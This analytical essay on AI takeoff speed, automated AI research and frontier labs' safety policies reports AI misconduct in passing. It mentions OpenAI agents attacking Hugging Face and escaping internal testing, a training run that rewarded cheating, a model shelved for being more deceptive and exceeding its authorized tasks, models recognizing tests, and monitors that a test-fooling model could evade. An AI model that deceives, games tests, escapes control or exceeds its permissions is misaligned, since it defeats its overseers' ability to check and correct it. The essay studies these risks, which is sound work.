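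xAI's safety record is poor. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. xAI blamed new instructions, including one telling the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. This was a small case of a system following its instructions in a way its makers hadn't intended. The company released its next model, Grok 4, a day after the incident but didn't publish a safety report on it until August. Around the start of 2026, Grok made sexualized images of real women and of children at users' request, and xAI restricted the feature after an outcry and official investigations.

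xAI does have a written safety policy. The August 2025 version dealt with loss of control partly through a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and allowed a release if the model lied less than half the time. That is a low standard for a company whose safety plan rests on truth-seeking. In September 2026 Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, notes. His career suggests that believing in the danger doesn't by itself make a developer more careful.

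### The Chinese developers

China's leading developers have mostly neither accepted nor rejected the early writers' arguments in public. Alibaba has come closest to discussing them. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. He described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then acts to help them, and finally surpasses them through "self-iteration". Wu's business plan relies on the same idea of self-improvement as Good's argument. He spoke mainly about the opportunity and the data centres it would need, and hardly at all about control.

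DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI might be two, five or ten years away but would arrive in our lifetimes. He discussed research, prices and hiring, but not an intelligence explosion. Chen Deli, one of his senior researchers, was gloomier at a conference in November 2025, saying that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that technology companies should then act as society's "defenders". Moonshot's 2025 report on its model Kimi K2 says that agents could gain superhuman abilities by learning from their own experience instead of from human examples, but it doesn't discuss the consequences.

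None of this shows that the companies think the danger is imaginary, because a developer may have worries that it doesn't publish. DeepSeek in particular rarely comments publicly on anything except its models.

They have said more about misuse. Moonshot tested Kimi K2 with requests for help with crime, misinformation and other harms, including attempts to trick it into answering. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that other developers can use to screen out unsafe questions and answers. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1 on its own was about as safe as an older OpenAI model, and considerably safer with an external filter. But anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter.

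## What does recent evidence say about takeoff speed?

The early writers made different predictions about the years before superintelligence. Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research noticeably while still mediocre at it, with visible effects on the economy. Yudkowsky thought better AI might barely help with research until it suddenly took over. Hanson thought no developer would get far ahead of the others.

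For years nobody could check the arguments about takeoff speed, because AI did too little AI research to measure. In 2026 developers began to publish figures, and outside investigators examined some of the evidence behind them.

### How much of the research does AI do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

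Running time is a poor measure of results, so OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether the agents had succeeded. It sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person and left out those with an unclear outcome. In a November follow-up with the same title, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

That average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex jobs in inference coding, which is work on the code that runs finished models. In the first half of the year, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents also did very little high-level planning.

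The doubling from 23% to 46% has a larger effect on longer projects. If a project consisted of three such tasks in a row, and success at one didn't affect the others, an agent would have finished the whole project unaided about 1% of the time in March and 10% of the time in October. Steady progress on short tasks can therefore look like a sudden jump on long ones, so Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be partly right.

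Anthropic's figures rose faster. Stan reports that AI's share of the code the company approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did under only light supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An S-shaped curve through those two points would reach 90% in January 2027, but two points are too few to establish a curve, and Anthropic presumably handed over the easiest work first.

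### Has research become faster?

Writing more code is not the same as making more progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR who was giving his own opinion, estimated what this meant for a researcher's total output. His simplest formula is:

**increase in output = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)**

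If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with code, the answer is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The eightfold increase in code is also evidence against one kind of bottleneck. If code were useless without a matching amount of thinking and discussion, researchers would put the time they saved into more of both. They could at most double that work, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code.

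However, some of the extra code may be padding. In an early-2025 METR trial, programmers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when allowed to use AI. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa settled on an estimate that output had increased about 2.5 times. Research also needs computing power, and by a formula he took from Ryan Greenblatt, even the 2.8-fold increase would speed up research overall by only about 1.8 times.

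Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, hiring and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

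The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could use it, then compared the slope of the scores before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep. How much to trust that number depends on the choices behind it:

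| Analysis | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user fitted the same chart with one jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one.

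METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Outsiders can therefore check the chart, but much of the other evidence is unavailable to them.

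If the pace really has doubled, people must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in this investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. AI becomes more capable through more computing power and through better methods. If the computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
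2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally and only the people's work has sped up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up is higher still, perhaps ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12-fold, close to Cotra's figure. But they answered with emoji in a chat channel, and the METR trial showed how badly people can judge their own speed-up. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 3.5-fold speed-up would be enough to double the pace of progress, because the formula leaves out the first and third steps. The gap between 3.5 and 10 suggests how little anyone knows about the link between faster researchers and faster progress.

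Google DeepMind, by contrast, found in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. At the end of November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Google may have changed a great deal in a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely. No outside investigators have examined Google's data as METR examined Anthropic's.

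Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI improving AI. Epoch AI found that progress on three of the four measures of ability it studied, including its own index, had already sped up in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. AI did very little AI research then, and the cause seems to have been a new training method that works best where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. The recent acceleration could partly have a similar cause.

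On the whole, the record fits Christiano's account of the approach better than Yudkowsky's. AI was mediocre at AI research first, and people could see it helping. That stage may be short, though, since lightly supervised work at Anthropic went from almost nothing to a quarter of the total in five months. Hanson's expectation has also held so far among the leaders. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November, and about a week later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. This comparison covers only released models.

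Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Evidence about takeoff speed may therefore get worse just as it becomes more important.

### Would the process keep accelerating?

Anthropic added staff and hardware throughout the period METR studied, so its faster pace doesn't show what AI could do alone. What AI could do alone depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Each doubling of software quality comes sooner than the last only if *r* is above 1.

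Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6 at the moment of full automation, with a middle estimate of 1.2. This range includes both a slowdown and an intelligence explosion. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the one before, and progress would soon become very slow. At 1.2, each doubling would take 11% less time than the one before, and at 3.6 it would take 39% less.

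A rough calculation shows why it is so hard to narrow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make computing about three times as useful each year, which is 1.6 doublings. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which is 1.7 doublings a year. Suppose the number of researchers doubles once a year. The answer then depends on what counts as research effort:

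| What drives progress | Doublings of effort per year | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Computing power and researchers equally | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Researchers | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The middle row's *r* of 1.2 falls to about 0.6 if computing power and researchers matter equally but the hardware stays fixed, because doubling the number of AI researchers then adds only half a doubling of effort. At that value, the explosion dies out. However, better software may let researchers run the same experiments with less hardware. If the hardware needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, *r* returns to 1.2. Much of the argument over a software explosion is about whether the important experiments would come to need less hardware in this way or whether researchers would keep needing huge training runs to learn anything new.

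Even a value above 1 might not produce a runaway. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord also describes a kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical.

### The Cambridge paper

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published the paper "Intelligence Explosion" through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and vice president at Meta. They wrote in a personal capacity.

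Their main claim, close to Good's, was that using AI to automate AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and compress years of progress into months or less. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) describes one of their scenarios, in which a year's worth of advances takes weeks. Unlike Good, they could cite Anthropic's figures on code and lightly supervised work, and similar evidence from OpenAI.

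They also extrapolated from some tentative trends, which suggested that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They estimated that once AI reached expert level, a single frontier developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers, an instance of the hardware overhang discussed earlier.

The paper expected some of the results to be good, such as medical cures arriving years earlier. It also named three dangers: AI could change society faster than people can adapt, people could lose control of it, and the institutions that limit power could weaken. It said that losing control could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction.

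They said an intelligence explosion might not happen if computing power ran short, some research proved hard to automate, each advance became harder than the last, or training runs took too long. But they thought governments should prepare before knowing whether one would happen, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

They asked governments to:

- find out how far developers have automated their research
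- require developers to report incidents
- bring in independent evaluators
- set safety requirements for testing powerful systems
- create ways to slow or pause some AI work if necessary
- prepare for the effects on society.

The requests make sense even to someone who doubts the forecast, because most would produce the information needed to check it. The METR investigation shows why the first request matters. Anthropic let the investigators in voluntarily and decided what the public could read. The paper's evidence has the same weakness, since its most striking figures come from companies that also employ some of its authors. Those authors know more about the subject than almost anyone, but most of their knowledge isn't available to readers.

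### The forecasts

In November, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than people at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

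In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the doubling METR reported is several months ahead of that scenario. Kokotajlo, the project's founder, gives superintelligence a better than even chance before 2029. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and a long-standing sceptic of software-only explosions, gives the same outcome about a 20% chance.

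Christiano's and Kokotajlo's estimates are closer than they sound. If the chance were one in three each year, it would reach about 57% by the end of 2028. Erdil's figure works out to roughly 10% a year. All three are judgments rather than measurements, and Christiano's applies only if nobody slows down. But even the lowest is high for an event that might end human control of the future.

Others have forecast when AI will take over research, which is an earlier step:

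| Source | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, extending Anthropic's figures | Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a goal |
| The Cambridge authors | Months-long research projects automated by mid-2028, tentatively |

The dates are close together but not independent, because they draw on much of the same company data. Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, who studies these questions professionally, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A forecaster who was too cautious last year should adjust, but the error doesn't show by how much.

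Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, but calls this a naive extrapolation. It is uncertain whether the acceleration would compound. If faster research made AI better at research, and so sped up research further, a doubling of research speed now could soon become a tenfold speed-up. But if the doubling came mostly from automating the work easiest to automate, the next doubling could take much longer.

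### Compute, experiments and diffusion

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, has been making the sceptical case since at least 2014. He pointed out that superhuman organizations already work on improving their own intelligence. His favourite example was Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and a vast number of its own processors to design better processors. This led to many years of rapid progress, but no intelligence explosion. Naam thought each step up in intelligence would probably be harder than the last, so a smarter designer would not necessarily improve faster.

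Intel is a good counterexample to the idea that every feedback loop leads to runaway growth. It is a weaker guide to what happens when AI does all the research, because better chips never replaced Intel's engineers, whereas a developer can copy an AI that does research as soon as it has a spare computer.

Computing power may limit the speed of takeoff. OpenAI expects it to matter more as other obstacles disappear, and it is already scarce at the company. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power allotted to them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers immediately found other uses for about 85% of the freed computing power.

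Experiments also take time, as Amodei argued about biology. People at Anthropic used to skip some ideas because each would take a day or two to code, and now they test far more of them. But faster coding doesn't shorten a training run. If a new generation of models takes six months, with three for preparation and three for training, AI that made the preparation instantaneous would only double the pace. To go faster than that, researchers would have to learn more from small runs or find improvements that don't need a long run.

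*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the strongest reply to the sceptics from anyone who has seen the internal data, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The finding covers only one year, so progress could still hit a limit later.

The last objection is that even very capable AI might change the world slowly because of diffusion, the time a technology takes to spread. Electricity and computers took decades to change how most businesses worked. Patel rejected this argument in a December 2025 essay. He thought companies could put an AI that could do a person's job to work faster than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's files within minutes and employers could copy it once it had learned the work. If companies are slow to adopt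 AI, he argued, the more likely reason is that it still lacks important abilities, especially the ability to learn on the job.

Patel's reply removes one reason to expect a slow takeoff but adds another, because if current systems are missing something important, their high scores on well-specified tasks may exaggerate how close they are to replacing researchers. Diffusion also matters less for control than for the economy, because a developer can use its own models as soon as they are ready. Christiano told Patel that a system trained entirely in a data centre could still have abilities that left people with little chance against it.

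### Christiano's output test

In 2018 Christiano predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. World output is growing by about 3% a year, or less than 13% over four years, so by this measure takeoff hasn't visibly started.

The test is therefore still undecided, but if the short forecasts are right, little time is left for it to pass. If output grows by 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 to double over those four years. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output doubled during 2028, a four-year doubling could have come first only if output had grown by 83% in 2027. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year thus includes futures in which the takeoff would count as fast by his own test.

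Superintelligence might need several years to build the factories, power stations and robots required to double the economy in one year, and the economy could double over four years in the meantime. The test would then count the takeoff as slow, even if people had lost control of AI during the first of those years. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint in 2021.

AI companies' revenue should move earlier than world output. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that this revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold partway through 2026. If it equals 0.2% of world output and keeps growing eightfold a year, it would reach 1.6% after one year, 13% after two and 100% after three, which is impossible without enormous growth in output. Figures for the whole economy would look normal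 for most of that time. Revenue growth has since slowed, and Patel asked Christiano why it would if AI progress had doubled. A shortage of chips to serve customers could explain the slowdown, but so could models improving faster on tests than at work people will pay for.

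## What did the arguments change in company rules and decisions?

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow until AGI arrived. The company promised that, under certain conditions, it would stop competing to build AGI.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared the last stage of AGI development would become a race, with too little time to make systems safe. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

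This promise turns the race argument into a rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader 0.3 ahead of a hostile rival faces a 70% chance of disaster. If that rival withdraws and no others remain, the leader can take every precaution and the chance falls to zero. The promise reduces the risk less when there are more teams. With a third team 0.5 behind the leader, the second team's withdrawal cuts the chance only to 50%.

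OpenAI has never announced that it was using the clause. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board fired Sam Altman. Reuters reported that the board asked Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined both. There is no public evidence that the board had the clause in mind.

The clause is also easy to avoid, since OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, close to AGI and ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, so each can deny that the other is about to win. But some project may soon meet the two-year condition. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, which favours superintelligence before 2029, implies that one probably will.

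In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise, along with a cap on investors' returns, as a way of giving the company the right incentives. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026 it published new principles without the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact, so the company has not clearly withdrawn the promise.

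Altman suggested a different remedy that April. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. He had told Musk something similar in 2015. Sharing the technology addresses the fear of a dictator, but it does not give a careful developer more time.

### Thresholds for automated research

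Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that names dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. Much of their content concerns misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but all three also cover AI that does AI research. The main reason to treat that ability as dangerous is Good's argument that AI could build better AI, which could then do the same.

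The companies revise these documents often. This was the position in 2025:

| Framework | What triggers the rule | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Strong security and a written case that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable |
| | AI progress covers two average years' ground in one | The same, with stronger security |
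| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "High": AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security |
| | "Critical": AI is a superhuman researcher, or new generations arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months | Development stops until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | Strong security and a review of the safety case |
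| | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stronger security |

Some of these triggers depend on how much of the research AI can do, which is roughly Bostrom's crossover. Others depend on how fast progress has become, which companies can apply only after the speed-up has begun. At five times the 2024 pace, a company that waited three months to be sure would see 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it stopped. OpenAI's other test for "Critical", a superhuman research agent, might give an earlier warning.

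The companies also disagree about how much acceleration is too much. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, which would probably meet Google's condition and roughly match Anthropic's 2025 one, but is less than half of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. These comparisons are rough because METR used a different starting period and measure of progress. METR's estimate was also very uncertain, so a company may not be able to tell whether it has crossed even a precisely worded threshold.

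### What the companies loosened and tightened

Anthropic has made the largest change. In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, regardless of what rivals did. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now says that if it is ahead of its rivals, it will delay development "as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or is no longer ahead.

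This matches the race model's prediction that a leader will take as many precautions as its lead allows. Tying the delay to the lead also limits what the rule can achieve. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the rule could probably require a delay of a few months at most. It would not require a company in second place to delay.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a further update to the threshold for automated research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected to the loss of the unilateral promise. Calvin also criticized Anthropic's separate compliance document because it contained no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. This is a serious gap because automated research is internal use. Amodei defended both changes as necessary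 for flexibility.

In 2023 OpenAI treated self-improvement as part of a broader risk category, autonomy, but in April 2025 it made self-improvement a separate category. The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change publicly.

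Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025 by extending safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its research thresholds. This was sensible, since a model can speed up research without going on sale. But Google has said that whether it follows the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules.

All three companies have therefore used the race argument to justify exceptions as well as rules. Each exception is reasonable for the company that makes it, since a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful, but together the exceptions make the rules weakest when competition is most intense.

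Amodei now wants governments to solve this problem. He proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). This would require every American developer to do roughly what Anthropic stopped promising to do alone.

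### What outsiders found

Anthropic's 186-page August report applies the old arguments about control in some detail. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The limitations it lists include two of the early arguments, restated as things for a company to check: models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks (Bostrom's treacherous turn), and abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale (Yudkowsky's sudden jump).

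Arguments of this kind are strongest when the safeguards fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance of hidden misalignment, and safeguards would stop the resulting harm 60% of the time. That leaves a 2% chance of harm. But a model that could fool the tests might also be good at fooling the monitors. The safeguards would then fail more often when they were needed, and the chance of harm would be closer to 5%. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may have caught mistakes but can't be an independent check on whether Claude is trustworthy.

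*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report itself, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because their training or the company's safeguards had made them safe. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from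 the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This is less reassuring than the word "low" implies, because it relies on the models' abilities being limited, and Anthropic is working to expand them. METR's review was also fairly light, since it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

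By November METR had much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even with much of the same evidence, Anthropic and METR could not be sure whether the models had crossed it.

Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this problem is general. She writes that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own rules, but that is of limited use if the rules depend on judgments nobody can check.

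### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI slowed down after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Cotra reports that, to improve safety, both OpenAI and Anthropic cut back reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Reinforcement learning was a natural place to start because one of OpenAI's training runs had rewarded cheating.

OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, but the slowdown was limited because researchers soon put most of the freed computing power to other uses. After agents escaped again in September, the company paused training of its most capable models a second time.

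OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. This is the clearest case of a developer withholding a finished model because of concerns about control.

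OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision left customers without a new model for only weeks. The system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the successor also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If models increasingly recognize tests, a rule that holds back models that fail them will become less useful.

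In September Paul Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee and the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that rapid acceleration could lead to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He thought full automation of AI research could be anywhere from several months to several years away. He did not mean his appointment as an endorsement, and he asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

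The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, so Christiano has some power. But a veto over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing. He also wants more than the company has agreed to. In November he said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

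### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

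At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

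The waiting period is the step most closely tied to the argument about recursive self-improvement, because it lengthens each cycle of improvement. It is a sixth to a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

The AI Futures Project put both measures into its forecasting model, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median results:

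| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain. But a six-week delay can set Anthropic back by only days, because research continues in the meantime and the January run will start with better methods than a November run would have had. Anthropic mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that help would have made research 6% faster, the loss is 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

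Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because it is a large part of the lead a frontier company usually has. He and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei is measuring how much of its lead Anthropic gives up and Lifland is measuring how much AI is delayed. The delay was also meant to allow time for preparation, as well as to postpone dangerous capabilities. Engineers who need six weeks to secure the model's weights before training starts get the full six weeks, not two days. The delay is therefore more useful for preparing for one model than for slowing the takeoff.

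### Real change or small change?

These decisions required sacrifices, which suggests that the arguments had a real influence. In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed other choices that required sacrifices, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying the Mythos model, supporting California's AI safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Many employees also took the danger seriously enough to sign the open letter on pacing, but *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

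The case against is mostly about scale. Calvin's complaints included computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, the largest ever. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had remarked in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay the offering.

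Amodei answers that the computing deals and similar spending are ordinary business, and that a careful company has more influence at the frontier. A company that believes it must lead to make the industry safer will spend as heavily as one that only wants to win, so spending alone can't show which kind of company it is.

Promises that would require a large sacrifice are better evidence of the arguments' effect, and the companies have a poor record on those. OpenAI left its promise to step aside out of its new principles without ever having acted on it, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if others did not less than two and a half years after making it. Both companies had made these promises when AGI seemed further away. The steps they took in 2026 were smaller, but they carried them out, and each step delayed the company by weeks without losing it the lead.

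Lifland welcomes Anthropic's steps but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. He would also rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than hold back models that lack a convincing safety case. Such a limit would be much easier to verify than a model's safety, but no company has adopted one.
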